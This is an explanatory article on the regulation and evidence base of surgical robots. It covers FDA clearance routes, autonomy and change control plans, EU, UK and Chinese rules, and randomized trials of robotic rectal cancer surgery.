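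Medtronic applied for Hugo's clearance in March 2025 and received it 268 days later. The FDA record of the decision links it to a trial called Expand URO, which enrolled 144 patients with conditions such as prostate, kidney or bladder cancer at six sites. The trial had no comparison group, so the researchers measured Hugo's results against goals they had set in advance. Such trials typically count serious complications in the first weeks and conversions to another kind of surgery. O'Shea (2025) reports in *FDA clears Medtronic’s Hugo robotic-assisted surgery system* that Hugo met its main safety and effectiveness goals.

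The operations are removal of the prostate (prostatectomy), kidney (nephrectomy) and bladder (cystectomy). Medtronic (2025) says that US surgeons do about 230,000 of these a year, and it calls Expand URO, which had 144 patients, the largest trial of its kind ever completed for a robot with several ports. Clarke (2025) goes further in *FDA grants clearance to Hugo robotic-assisted surgery system for urologic procedures*, writing that the trial "established" Hugo's safety and efficacy.

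That claim is too strong for a trial of 144 patients. Even if none of them had a particular complication, its true rate could be as high as about 2%, with 95% confidence. If a third of the patients had each operation, the upper limit for any one operation would be about 6%. The trial is reasonable evidence that trained surgeons can complete these operations with Hugo and that gross problems are uncommon, but it is too small to reveal a fault that injures one patient in 500.

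The required follow-up study is meant to fill some of this gap. The FDA's letter gave Medtronic 30 days to propose a study plan. Once the agency approves the plan, the company has 12 months to enroll the first patient, two years to enroll 20% of the patients and four years to enroll them all. Missing these deadlines can make further sales illegal. The FDA expected to settle the plan within 60 days of clearance, so enrollment could run until early 2030. By then, hospitals would have used Hugo for more than four years, and the final report would come later. The order that requires this study does not apply to da Vinci SP because that robot is in the older endoscope category.

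CMR had less to prove for Versius Plus because it was changing a robot that the FDA had already authorized. The FDA (2025) cleared Versius Plus in the same category as Versius and Hugo. According to Innolitics' copy of the *FDA 510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025), the application covered near-infrared imaging, new software, more instruments and different materials in existing ones. Near-infrared light makes an injected dye glow, which can help a surgeon see the bile ducts or check the blood supply.

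Engineers can test most such changes without operating on anyone. They can photograph dye samples of known strength, run the new software through the old software's tests, and wear out instruments made of the new material. A clearer picture of the ducts might reduce injuries, but showing that would take a trial in patients. CMR Surgical calls Versius Plus a second-generation robot, and the robot's US clearance still covers only gallbladder removal.

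Johnson & Johnson's Ottava is a surgical robot with arms built into the operating table. Its US trial began in 2025 with gastric bypass, in which the surgeon makes a small pouch from the stomach and joins it to the bowel. BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026) reports that the authorization also covers stomach removal, sleeve surgery, hiatal hernia repair, and removal of the gallbladder and appendix. Gastric bypass is one of the harder operations in this group because it involves a lot of sewing. Success with it is a fair sign that the robot can handle simpler work, although the typical dangers differ. For example, gallbladder removal involves cutting near the bile duct, which an ordinary bypass does not.

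Johnson & Johnson says Ottava takes up 30% to 50% less space than robots on carts or booms. This could matter to a hospital with small operating rooms, but it doesn't directly affect safety. A competitor that builds its own robot into a table can now cite Ottava as a predicate and may need less evidence than the company did.

### What clearance does not prove

When the FDA clears a robot for removing prostates, it has decided that the robot is about as safe and effective for its intended use as an earlier device, often another robot. A company can therefore follow the rules without comparing robotic surgery with ordinary keyhole surgery, even though many patients have to choose between the two.

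US rules forbid a manufacturer to suggest that 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval. The FDA's letter to Medtronic refers to this rule, but news coverage often blurs the distinction. BNN Bloomberg's report on Ottava, for example, describes Hugo as "approved". Surgeons may legally use a cleared robot for operations outside its clearance, but the manufacturer may not promote such uses.

A trial that could show a benefit has to be far larger than the trials used to support most clearances. Suppose 10% of patients have a serious complication after keyhole surgery and a robot would cut this to 8%. A randomized trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In cancer surgery, researchers would also have to wait years to see whether the tumor came back.

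Companies and the FDA have long disagreed about whether a robot should need that kind of evidence. At a 2015 workshop, speakers argued that the agency should treat robots like any other surgical tool, according to Medtech Insight's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015). On this view, a manufacturer would not have to provide cancer survival figures, just as a scalpel manufacturer does not. It would show that its instrument cuts and grips properly, and the surgeon would decide which operations to use it for.

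The FDA began to clear new robots for specific operations. Its *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of robots for removing breasts. The agency added that it had not authorized any robot specifically to prevent or treat cancer. In response, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) complained in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* that the agency was treating robots "almost as if they were therapeutics".

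Comparing a surgical robot to a scalpel is fair only if the robot leaves the operation unchanged, including how the surgeon reaches the tissue. In a robotic mastectomy, the surgeon works through a small, hidden incision and might leave behind tissue that open surgery would have removed. No bench test can show whether this happens often enough to matter. The FDA nevertheless took down its warnings in 2024 and cleared the da Vinci SP for nipple-sparing mastectomies in December 2025. Opponents have asked the agency to withdraw the clearance for that use.

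Hugo's clearance has the same ambiguity. Surgeons remove prostates and bladders mostly because of cancer, but the official wording mentions only "minimally invasive urologic surgical procedures". A patient with prostate cancer can conclude from the clearance that Hugo is fit for removing a prostate, but cannot tell from it whether the cancer is less likely to return than after another kind of surgery.

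### The draft guidance of September 2026

In 2015, the FDA asked for advice on testing surgical robots. Its notice for that year's workshop listed bench and animal tests, training, and instruments from other manufacturers among the open questions. The first formal guidance on the subject seems to be the draft it published in September 2026, according to Medmarc. The draft covers robots that a surgeon controls from a console in the same operating room. It excludes remote surgery, autonomous robots and robots that steer catheters, although the agency says some of the advice may also apply to remote and autonomous systems.

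Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the 50-page draft sets criteria for stability, latency, how instruments move and hold their position, and the surgeon's view. The draft also covers software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilization, clinical data, labeling and training.

A robot arm is stable if it settles where it should instead of shaking. If the controller's measurement of the arm's position arrives late, the arm may have passed its target before the correction takes effect. The controller then corrects in the other direction, again too late, and the arm swings back and forth. Engineers can test for this by pushing the arm or giving it a sudden command, then recording how long it takes to come to rest. They have to repeat the test with the heaviest instrument and with the arm fully extended, because an arm that is steady when folded may shake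 at full reach.

To measure latency, testers can film the hand control and the surgeon's screen together with a high-speed camera. At 1,000 frames a second, a gap of 80 frames between the hand's movement and the picture of the instrument moving means a delay of 80 ms. This measures the delay along the whole path from hand to screen, including the robot's camera and display. The longest delay matters more than the average, since a robot that usually responds in 80 ms but occasionally takes 500 ms could surprise a surgeon during a cut.

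Engineers test position control by commanding an instrument's tip to follow a known path and measuring where it goes. Small errors at the joints grow with distance from the joint. If an instrument reaches 200 mm beyond its pivot, an error of 0.1 degrees in its angle puts the tip about 0.35 mm off. An error of half a degree puts it about 1.7 mm off, which is wider than many of the blood vessels that surgeons try to spare. A surgeon watching the screen will correct a steady error without noticing it, so sudden jumps are more dangerous.

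Bench tests like these assess only the machine, so clinical data are needed to assess the surgeon and machine together. The labeling lists the operations that the data support. Training has been contentious for years. Medtech Insight reported in 2015 that Intuitive and surgeons disagreed about who should lead it. A small FDA survey from the same period found that even surgeons experienced with da Vinci had struggled to learn its complex controls. The FDA can require a manufacturer to offer a training course and test whether the course works, but it has no authority over how a hospital decides who may operate.

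On November 23, 2026, the Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device companies, urged the FDA to make its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices "more risk based and less prescriptive", in a letter listed by Targeted News Service. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also wanted a more risk-based approach, and clearer expectations on cybersecurity and training, according to another Targeted News Service item. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation.

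A risk-based approach would let a manufacturer do less testing where a failure could do less harm. This is sensible up to a point, since a robot with no wireless parts does not need a wireless test. But the international standard for surgical robots already lets each manufacturer set its own limit for acceptable risk and judge its robot against it. If the final guidance does the same, the FDA's reviewers will have little shared basis for comparing two robots. FDA guidance is also not legally binding, so a company with a better test can already propose it.

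The request to limit cybersecurity requirements is harder to support, because many robots connect to hospital networks and few staff know their organization's cybersecurity policy. It is less clear how much animal testing to require. STAR, the robot that sewed pig intestine, placed far fewer stitches correctly in live pigs than on artificial tissue. This supports keeping some live tests, although a surgeon at a console can adapt to swelling or bleeding better than STAR did. Simulators could replace part of the animal work if manufacturers first showed that simulator results match those from animals, which few researchers have done.

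The draft guidance may soon be finalized. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

### Europe, Britain and China

The main markets do not all use the same risk scale or put a robot like da Vinci in the same risk class.

| Market | Usual class | Who reviews the robot | Main question |
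|---|---|---|---|
| United States | II of three | FDA | Is it equivalent to a device already on sale? |
| European Union | IIb, second highest of four | A notified body | Do its benefits outweigh its risks, given current medical practice? |
| Great Britain | Usually IIb | An approved body, or a notified body in the EU | Much the same as in the EU |
| China | III of three | National Medical Products Administration | Is it safe and effective, usually with Chinese clinical data? |

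Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, notified bodies review surgical robots. These are organizations, many of them private companies, that national authorities designate and supervise. The manufacturer pays a notified body to audit its quality system and examine its technical file. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the robot.

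The technical file must include a clinical evaluation. The manufacturer lists its claims for the robot, gathers the available studies and judges their quality. It then decides whether the evidence supports the claims, and runs its own study if there are gaps. After the robot goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data and updating the evaluation.

In Europe, a manufacturer can use evidence from a similar device, but the conditions are stricter than in the United States. The two devices must be so alike in technology, materials and clinical use that no difference would matter to patients, and the manufacturer needs enough access to the other device's data to prove it. A competitor is unlikely to grant that access, so long chains of devices relying on each other's evidence are less likely in Europe. In the United States, Medtronic could name CMR's robot as its predicate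 without CMR's permission.

Europe's stricter rule on equivalence has not made it slower than the US to let robots onto the market. Hugo received its CE mark in October 2021, more than four years before its US clearance. But European patients can see less of the evidence. The FDA publishes a summary of each 510(k) decision or a statement of how to obtain the information, while the EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which excludes most surgical robots.

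Great Britain has its own mark and regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, but it still accepts devices with a CE mark. A manufacturer with a European certificate therefore needs little new evidence to sell a robot there. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

The more demanding British review considers whether the National Health Service should use the robot. In April 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, conditionally recommended 11 robotic systems. Five were for soft-tissue surgery, including da Vinci, Hugo and Versius, and six were for orthopedic surgery. NICE judged the robots promising enough for hospitals to use for three years while hospitals and manufacturers collect more evidence on matters such as complications, length of stay and cost. It will then review the robots again.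 NICE asks manufacturers to compare robotic surgery with ordinary surgery, which the FDA does not require, but only after hospitals have bought the machines.

China puts surgical robots in its highest risk class. A manufacturer normally has to send the robot for laboratory testing and provide clinical data, often from a trial in Chinese hospitals with da Vinci as the comparison. The manufacturer must renew the registration every five years. A faster procedure for devices that the regulator considers innovative has helped domestic companies.

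Chinese hospitals also need a government permit to install a robot for keyhole surgery, and the authorities limit the number of permits. A manufacturer can therefore have a registered robot that few hospitals are allowed to buy. The limit controls spending more than safety, but it also affects the evidence, because it concentrates the robots in large hospitals where results may be better than elsewhere.

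## How would regulators clear a robot that acts on its own or keeps learning?

The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 leaves out autonomous robots and robots operated from outside the operating room. Their manufacturers can still apply to sell them, but have no specific advice on what evidence to submit. US law has no separate route for autonomous machines, so the FDA would have to use one of its three existing routes.

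The excluded group is large because even a surgeon across the corridor from the patient is operating remotely under the draft's definition, as reported by Medmarc. The FDA has not yet explained how it would clear autonomous surgical robots, but in August 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which is part of the same government department, announced up to $175.3 million over five years for them, including catheter robots to treat strokes.

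### The December 2026 workshop

The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on December 2 and 3, 2026. In its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to describe their experience with such robots. According to Medmarc, the workshop's four topics were terminology, technical considerations, likely benefits and risks, and future policy, including policy for robots still in development.

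The FDA's working definition of autonomy is very broad. At a military health symposium, Heather Agler, deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, defined autonomous devices as those that perform tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention" (*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, 2026). Her examples include insulin pumps, implanted heart devices and imaging software that helps doctors find abnormalities, although doctors using such software usually still make the decision. The definition would also cover AquaBeam, the water-jet robot that has been on the US market since 2017, so it doesn't show manufacturers which robots need more evidence.

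The first risk on Agler's list is that a robot carries out an error before anyone can interrupt it. Others are over-reliance on the robot and surgeons distrusting a good robot and overriding it, so that patients lose the benefit.

Remote control and autonomy are different problems, but they overlap when a connection fails. A remotely operated robot that loses its connection can hold still, but if it is halfway through tying off an artery, the safest option might be to finish the knot. It would then be operating autonomously for a few seconds, and the FDA would have to decide whether to test it as an autonomous robot.

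### Testing the three routes

A manufacturer usually has to test a new kind of robot on patients before applying to sell it. If the device poses serious risks, the study needs an investigational device exemption, which means that both the FDA and an ethics board must approve it. The manufacturer can also ask the FDA for written feedback on its plans, which Agler says takes about 70 days. She recommends asking early because adding an autonomous function can change a device's class, and a class II robot may then need premarket approval (PMA).

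Suppose a company wants 510(k) clearance for a robot that sews bowel by itself, using a learned policy. It could name a plan-executing robot such as TSolution One as the predicate, since both move a tool without a surgeon's hand on it, but TSolution One has a different intended use, preparing bone for an implant. Da Vinci has the right intended use, but the surgeon makes every stitch. The FDA's 2014 guidance on the 510(k) route does not allow a company to take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. With da Vinci as the only predicate, the application should fail because the new robot raises a safety question that da Vinci did not, which is whether the software can tell the bowel from the tissue around it.

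The 510(k) route suits smaller steps toward autonomy. Moon Surgical's Maestro uses machine learning to track the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centered in the picture. The FDA cleared it through a 510(k), which was reasonable because the surgeon sees a bad view at once and a bad view rarely does harm by itself. The risk is that other companies use Maestro as the predicate for a robot that holds tissue aside, and later use that robot as the predicate for one that cuts.

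AquaBeam is a good precedent for De Novo authorization. The FDA created a new category for it, with special controls that include clinical tests that record adverse events, animal tests showing that the jet spares neighboring tissue, and training for doctors. For a sewing robot, the controls could require each manufacturer to measure how often the joined bowel leaks in patients and how often surgeons have to take over.

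De Novo works less well for the second robot in a category. Unlike bone mills, which make nearly the same cut when they follow the same plan, policies trained on different operations may fail in different patients, so good results with the first sewing robot would be weak evidence about the second. The FDA could solve this with a special control requiring new clinical data for every new policy, but manufacturers would then need nearly as much evidence for De Novo as for PMA.

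PMA avoids the problem because each manufacturer has to prove its own robot safe and effective, but this requires a large trial. Suppose bowel joins leak in 5% of patients when surgeons sew them, and the manufacturer wants to show that its robot's leak rate is less than 3 percentage points higher. If the robot is as good as the surgeons, a randomized trial needs about 830 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this. Hugo's US trial had 144 patients in total. Even the larger trial would have a 19% chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 500.

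In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* (2025), a working draft from a committee of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues propose three tiers of risk. The top tier includes autonomous systems and any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself. These would need De Novo or PMA, plus randomized trials. They argue that a doctor can often check a wrong diagnosis against other evidence, but nobody has time to check a wrong cut. This is a good reason to regulate surgical AI more strictly than diagnostic AI.

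The tiers need work. Semi-autonomous devices appear in both the middle and top tiers. The top tier's examples include Versius, a telemanipulator whose movements are all controlled by the surgeon, while Maestro, which does move by itself, is in the middle tier. Versius can do more harm than a camera arm, but da Vinci can too, so potential harm doesn't by itself explain why Versius is in the top tier.

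It would be better to ask whether a surgeon could stop a mistake before it did lasting damage. On that test, the routes might look like this:

| Robot | Most suitable US route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera arm with learned tracking | 510(k) | The surgeon sees a bad view at once |
| Bone mill with a learned planner | 510(k), with extra tests of the planner | The surgeon can check the plan before the cut |
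| Bowel-sewing robot that waits for approval of each stitch | De Novo, with clinical data | The surgeon can replace most bad stitches |
| Robot that clips and cuts vessels without waiting | PMA | A wrong cut may be impossible to undo |

### Would the robot be practicing medicine?

Yang and colleagues raised a more basic objection when they proposed their scale of autonomy in 2017. The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and in the United States the states license doctors. A robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be a device that also practices medicine. If so, FDA clearance might not be enough, and state medical boards have no procedure for examining a robot.

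The law bars the FDA from interfering when a "health care practitioner" prescribes or uses a legally sold device for a patient. This limit is usually understood to protect human practitioners, so it would not cover a robot. The legal definition of a device also includes machines intended to treat disease. The FDA has long experience with machines that make decisions. An implanted defibrillator determines when to shock the heart, usually with no doctor present. In 2018 the agency authorized IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

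The rules for decision-support software also support the FDA's authority over robots that act on their own. Agler explains that software that advises a clinician is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four conditions, including that it does not process medical images and that the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. A robot that acts on camera images fails the first of these, and it fails the second if it acts before anyone can review its reasons. Congress has therefore given the FDA more authority over software that leaves less to human judgment.

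A stronger form of the objection is that a device review doesn't cover all of a surgeon's decisions. A surgeon also decides whether the patient needs the operation, makes sure the patient has agreed to it, and works out what to do about an unexpected tumor. A medical board can suspend a surgeon who repeatedly makes these decisions badly. Up to level 4, a licensed surgeon is still there to make them, but a level 5 robot might leave nobody responsible for them. One answer would be to require both state authorization and FDA clearance or approval, as the Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would do for AI that prescribes drugs.

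### Changing the robot after clearance

A manufacturer with a learned policy will want to retrain it as hospitals record more operations. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety needs a new application. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorize certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without applying again.

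Guzman and colleagues list the three parts of such a plan. The first describes each change the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making and testing those changes, with pass marks set beforehand. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

For the bowel-sewing robot, the company might state in the first part that it will retrain the same neural network every six months on new recordings of the same operation, made with the same instruments. In the protocol, it would list the hospitals that supply the recordings and explain how it removes bad ones. It would also set aside some patients for testing and keep all their operations out of the training data. The new version would have to place stitches nearly as well as the old one, or better, including in patients with scars from earlier surgery. A separate program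 that limits force and keeps the needle away from large vessels would stay unchanged.

A new control policy for a surgical robot is much harder to test than a new diagnostic program. A company can test a diagnostic program on stored scans because the program's conclusions don't change the scans. But a recording of an operation shows only how the tissue responded to the movements made that day. If the new policy pulls the thread in another direction, the recording can't show how the tissue would have responded, so the robot has to sew again to test the policy.

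If the old version places 90% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, and the plan requires proof that the new one is less than 2 percentage points worse, the company would need to test about 2,800 stitches with each version. At about 21 stitches per join, as in STAR's pig experiments, each version would need roughly 130 joins. A laboratory could do this on artificial tissue, but it would be impractical on live pigs. Because STAR did worse in live pigs than on artificial tissue, the plan should also require a few animal tests, then a limited release in which surgeons approve every stitch.

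| Proposed change | Could the FDA authorize it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more operations of the same kind | Yes, with fixed tests and pass marks |
| Support a new camera | Probably, if the plan names the camera and the tests |
| Sew faster | Perhaps, up to a speed the company has already tested |
| Treat children, if the robot is cleared only for adults | Generally no, because the patients differ |
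| Sew arteries as well as bowel | No, because this is a new intended use |
| Stop asking the surgeon to approve each stitch | No, because it removes a main safeguard |
| Let each robot retrain itself after every operation | In theory, but the testing would be impractical |

A policy that updates itself after every operation is the hardest to clear. FDA guidance allows plans that include automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals. But if 200 hospitals each had their own version, a failure at one would reveal little about the others, and no version would be in use long enough to build up a safety record. The policy would also learn increasingly from its own operations, including any repeated mistakes that surgeons had not corrected. A safer method is to collect data continuously but release a new version only after testing it. The company could first run the new version in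 the background, without letting it control the robot, and compare its proposed movements with what surgeons do.

Guzman and colleagues believe that change control plans can speed up improvements without weakening safety oversight. This is only true if the pass marks measure what matters to patients, and they say in the same draft that surgery lacks validated measures of this. A robot could meet a target for stitch spacing and still leave more leaks. They suggest that surgeons' societies help choose better measures, perhaps through the "collaborative communities" in which the FDA works with companies and clinicians. This seems sensible, since a manufacturer that picks its own measures has an interest in choosing ones its robot will pass.

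The societies have not settled how regulators should clear these robots. The agenda for the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Session* (2026) included questions for regulators about how to validate models that learn continuously and which change control plans would be acceptable.

When a company cites a competitor's robot as a predicate, US law requires it to compare its own robot with the version of the competitor's that the FDA originally cleared, before any changes under a plan. Otherwise, the cited robot could have already changed a great deal under its plan, which would lengthen the chain of predicates.

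### Generative AI and the confidential file

An FDA discussion paper of August 18, 2026 covers devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other output instead of picking from a fixed list. It could well apply to a robot like SRT-H, whose upper policy gives instructions in words. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asked whether systems need extra evaluation if they act in several steps, use outside tools or leave less opportunity for human review. An autonomous surgical robot would at least act in several steps and leave less opportunity for human review.

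The FDA (2026) proposed "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" to check such a device before it reaches patients, followed by monitoring in proportion to its risk. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* objects that these are essentially new names for what manufacturers already do: verification that a device meets its specification and validation that it meets its users' needs. It expects the hard part to be choosing sample sizes and statistical methods. These choices are hard for surgical robots because serious failures are rare.

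Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to their own products. A robot manufacturer may build its policy on one without knowing what data went into it. The paper's most practical idea is to let the model's developer send the FDA confidential information about it, which robot manufacturers could refer to in their own applications. The FDA already accepts similar "master files" for materials and components. Filing one does not authorize anything, so the agency would still have to review each robot.

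This would protect trade secrets and save the FDA from reviewing the same model many times. But the robot manufacturer would remain responsible for the risks of a component it cannot fully inspect. If the file recorded that the model often misjudged depth in smoke, for example, the FDA would know but the manufacturer might not. The developer should at least have to tell manufacturers about known failures. Each robot should also stay on a fixed version of the model, because otherwise an update by the developer could change every robot built on it at once.

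These ideas are not yet policy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether its ideas would fit the agency's existing legal powers. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. Taylor reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI and the final version of its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices.

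Under an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The two terms mean the same technology, and the FDA's website uses both during the change. A surgical robot described as having "SI" may have only a program that finds instruments in a camera image.

### Europe's AI Act

In the European Union, a surgical robot that uses AI may have to comply with the AI Act as well as the Medical Device Regulation. It counts as high-risk under the Act if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and device law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess the device. Most surgical robots meet the second condition because they are in class IIb, which requires this assessment.

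The first condition depends on the software. The act defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and it does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people. It therefore excludes an ordinary telemanipulator and probably a bone mill that follows a programmed path. It clearly covers a robot with a learned sewing policy. It might also cover Brainlab's Cirq, which is only at level 1, because a failure in its machine-learning software could endanger the patient. A robot with very little autonomy can therefore be high-risk under the act.

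Device law already requires risk management and a technical file. The AI Act also requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the patients the robot will treat. The robot must automatically log what it does, and if it keeps learning, the manufacturer must guard against it reinforcing its own errors. Hospitals must keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the robot. The notified body that assesses the robot under device law also checks the AI requirements, so the manufacturer does not need a certificate from a second organization.

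The act also requires human oversight. The University of Verona's *Workshop at ICRA 2024* (2024), a page for a session at a robotics conference, describes this as continuous supervision by someone who can step in, and concludes that an autonomous surgical robot must be able to switch seamlessly to control by a surgeon. The act's wording is less strict. People must be able to interrupt the system and to oversee it effectively while it is in use, to a degree that suits its risks and autonomy. This could still be demanding, because a stop button alone would hardly count as effective oversight if the tool moves too fast for a surgeon to react. A level 5 robot that operated with nobody watching would be very difficult to reconcile with the act.

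The EU's AI Act also lets manufacturers have changes assessed in advance. If the manufacturer specifies a change in its original application and the notified body assesses it, the change does not count as a "substantial modification" and needs no new assessment under the Act. The Medical Device Regulation has no matching rule, so the notified body may still have to approve a retrained policy as a significant change to the device.

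The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products such as surgical robots were due to apply from August 2, 2027, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to August 2, 2028. Robots already on sale by then are exempt until the manufacturer significantly changes their design, which gives companies a reason to launch early and then change little. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the act, where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

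## Do patients do better when a surgeon operates through a robot?

Patients do somewhat better with a robot in some operations, but researchers have found no difference in others. Robotic surgery for cervical cancer may prove harmful. Regulators can clear a robot without evidence that it works better than ordinary surgery, so the evidence comes from randomized trials, many of which began after hospitals had bought the machines. The robots in the trials below are all level 1, meaning the surgeon controls every movement.

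### Open or keyhole surgery as the comparison

Open surgery needs a long cut, which hurts, bleeds and can become infected. Keyhole surgery avoids the long cut whether or not a robot holds the instruments. A trial comparing robotic with open surgery therefore tests the small incisions and the robot together, and the incisions alone may explain any gain. If a trial compares robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery, any gain has to come from the robot.

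A trial shows what the robot adds only if it compares robotic surgery with keyhole surgery done without a robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients spend ten days in the hospital after open surgery and seven after keyhole surgery, with or without a robot. A trial against open surgery would correctly find that robotic patients go home three days sooner, but a trial against keyhole surgery without a robot would find no difference.

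In *Correspondence on “Robotic radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer”*, Rychlik, Bedyńska and Querleu (2025) responded to a review that credited robots with less blood loss, shorter hospital stays and fewer complications. They argued that these benefits hold against open surgery but not against keyhole surgery. The only randomized trial they knew of, ROBOGYN-1004, compared robotic with keyhole surgery for gynecologic cancers and did not find fewer severe complications with the robot.

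Comparing robotic surgery with open surgery is still fair when open surgery is the patient's real alternative, as it often is for pancreatic cancer. The Chinese trial of remote surgery used robots in both groups, so it cannot show whether robots help.

### Rectal cancer

Robotic surgery has a good chance of working better than keyhole surgery in the rectum, because the surgeon has to free the lower bowel and the fatty tissue around it deep in the pelvis, where straight instruments are hard to angle. The nerves that control the bladder and sexual function run close to the cut.

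The best evidence comes from REAL, a trial whose long-term results appeared in 2025. Researchers at 11 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 1,240 patients with cancer of the middle or lower rectum to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery, and analyzed 1,171 of them. The primary outcome, chosen in advance, was whether the cancer returned in or near the pelvis within three years. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, 2026) reports that it returned in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the keyhole group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' risk over time, was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.92).

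At those rates, using a robot instead of keyhole instruments would prevent one local recurrence for about every 42 patients. At three years, 87.2% of patients in the robot group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 83.4% in the keyhole group. Overall survival was 94.7% with the robot and 93.0% with keyhole instruments, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial's early results also favored the robot. BJS Academy's *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (2023) reports that cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue in 4.0% of patients who had robotic surgery and 7.2% of those who had keyhole surgery. Complications affected 16.2% of the robotic group and 23.1% of the keyhole group, and the robotic group went home a day earlier. A year after surgery, the robotic group still had better urinary function, and the men in it had better sexual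 function, according to Consultant360.

These are good results, but the main one depends on few events. In groups of nearly 600, roughly 9 patients had a recurrence after robotic surgery, against 23 in the other group. A few more recurrences in the robotic group would have made the difference statistically insignificant.

The older ROLARR trial had a less encouraging result. It enrolled 471 patients at 29 sites in 10 countries, and its primary outcome was conversion to open surgery. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, report conversion rates of 8.1% with the robot and 12.2% with keyhole surgery, an odds ratio of 0.61 (95% interval 0.31 to 1.21). Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of robotic-assisted vs conventional laparoscopic surgery on risk of conversion*, concluded that the robot has no advantage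 when surgeons have varying experience with it. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the interval runs from a two-thirds cut in the odds of conversion to a rise of a fifth.

A third trial, COLRAR in South Korea, stopped early because recruitment was slow. Its five-year results, published in 2026, showed that about 92% of its 295 patients were alive, whether they had robotic or laparoscopic surgery, according to STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026). Local control may have been better with the robot after chemoradiotherapy, but that finding came from an unplanned subgroup analysis.

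### Why ROLARR and REAL differ

The two trials' results on conversions differ little. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* gives REAL's conversion rates as 1.7% with the robot and 3.9% without, an odds ratio of about 0.43, compared with 0.61 in ROLARR. If the robot's true effect were the same in both trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about half the time.

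REAL's result was statistically significant largely because the trial was bigger than ROLARR. ROLARR would have needed about 850 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in conversions to open surgery from 12.2% to 8.1%, but it had about 235.

The trials' choice of outcome also explains some of the apparent conflict. A conversion to open surgery shows that the operation was difficult and leaves the patient with a larger wound, but it is a poor guide to whether the cancer will return. ROLARR was too small to settle whether robotic surgery affects recurrence, which is the question REAL's researchers designed their trial to answer.

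Patient selection is a weaker explanation. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes* attributes REAL's clearer result partly to its restriction to middle and low tumors, where straight instruments are hardest to use. But only 15% of ROLARR's patients were due to have the higher, easier operation. Surgeons in REAL also converted far fewer ordinary keyhole operations to open surgery than those in ROLARR (3.9% against 12.2%), so either REAL's patients were easier to operate on or its surgeons were better. If the patients were easier to operate on, the robot should have had less room to improve results.

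The trials conflict on function. ROLARR's researchers found no significant difference in bladder or sexual function at six months, according to *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?*, whereas REAL's found better function with the robot. Surgeons' experience is a plausible reason, because sparing nerves takes skill. Surgeons could join REAL only after completing their learning curve, while those in ROLARR needed just 30 previous keyhole or robotic rectal operations, at least 10 of them robotic.

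### The learning curve

A surgeon's results usually improve over the first few dozen operations with a new technique and then level off. This can distort a trial, because the surgeons may have more experience with the old method than with the new one. In the ROLARR trial, the typical patient's surgeon had done 91 keyhole rectal operations but only 50 robotic ones.

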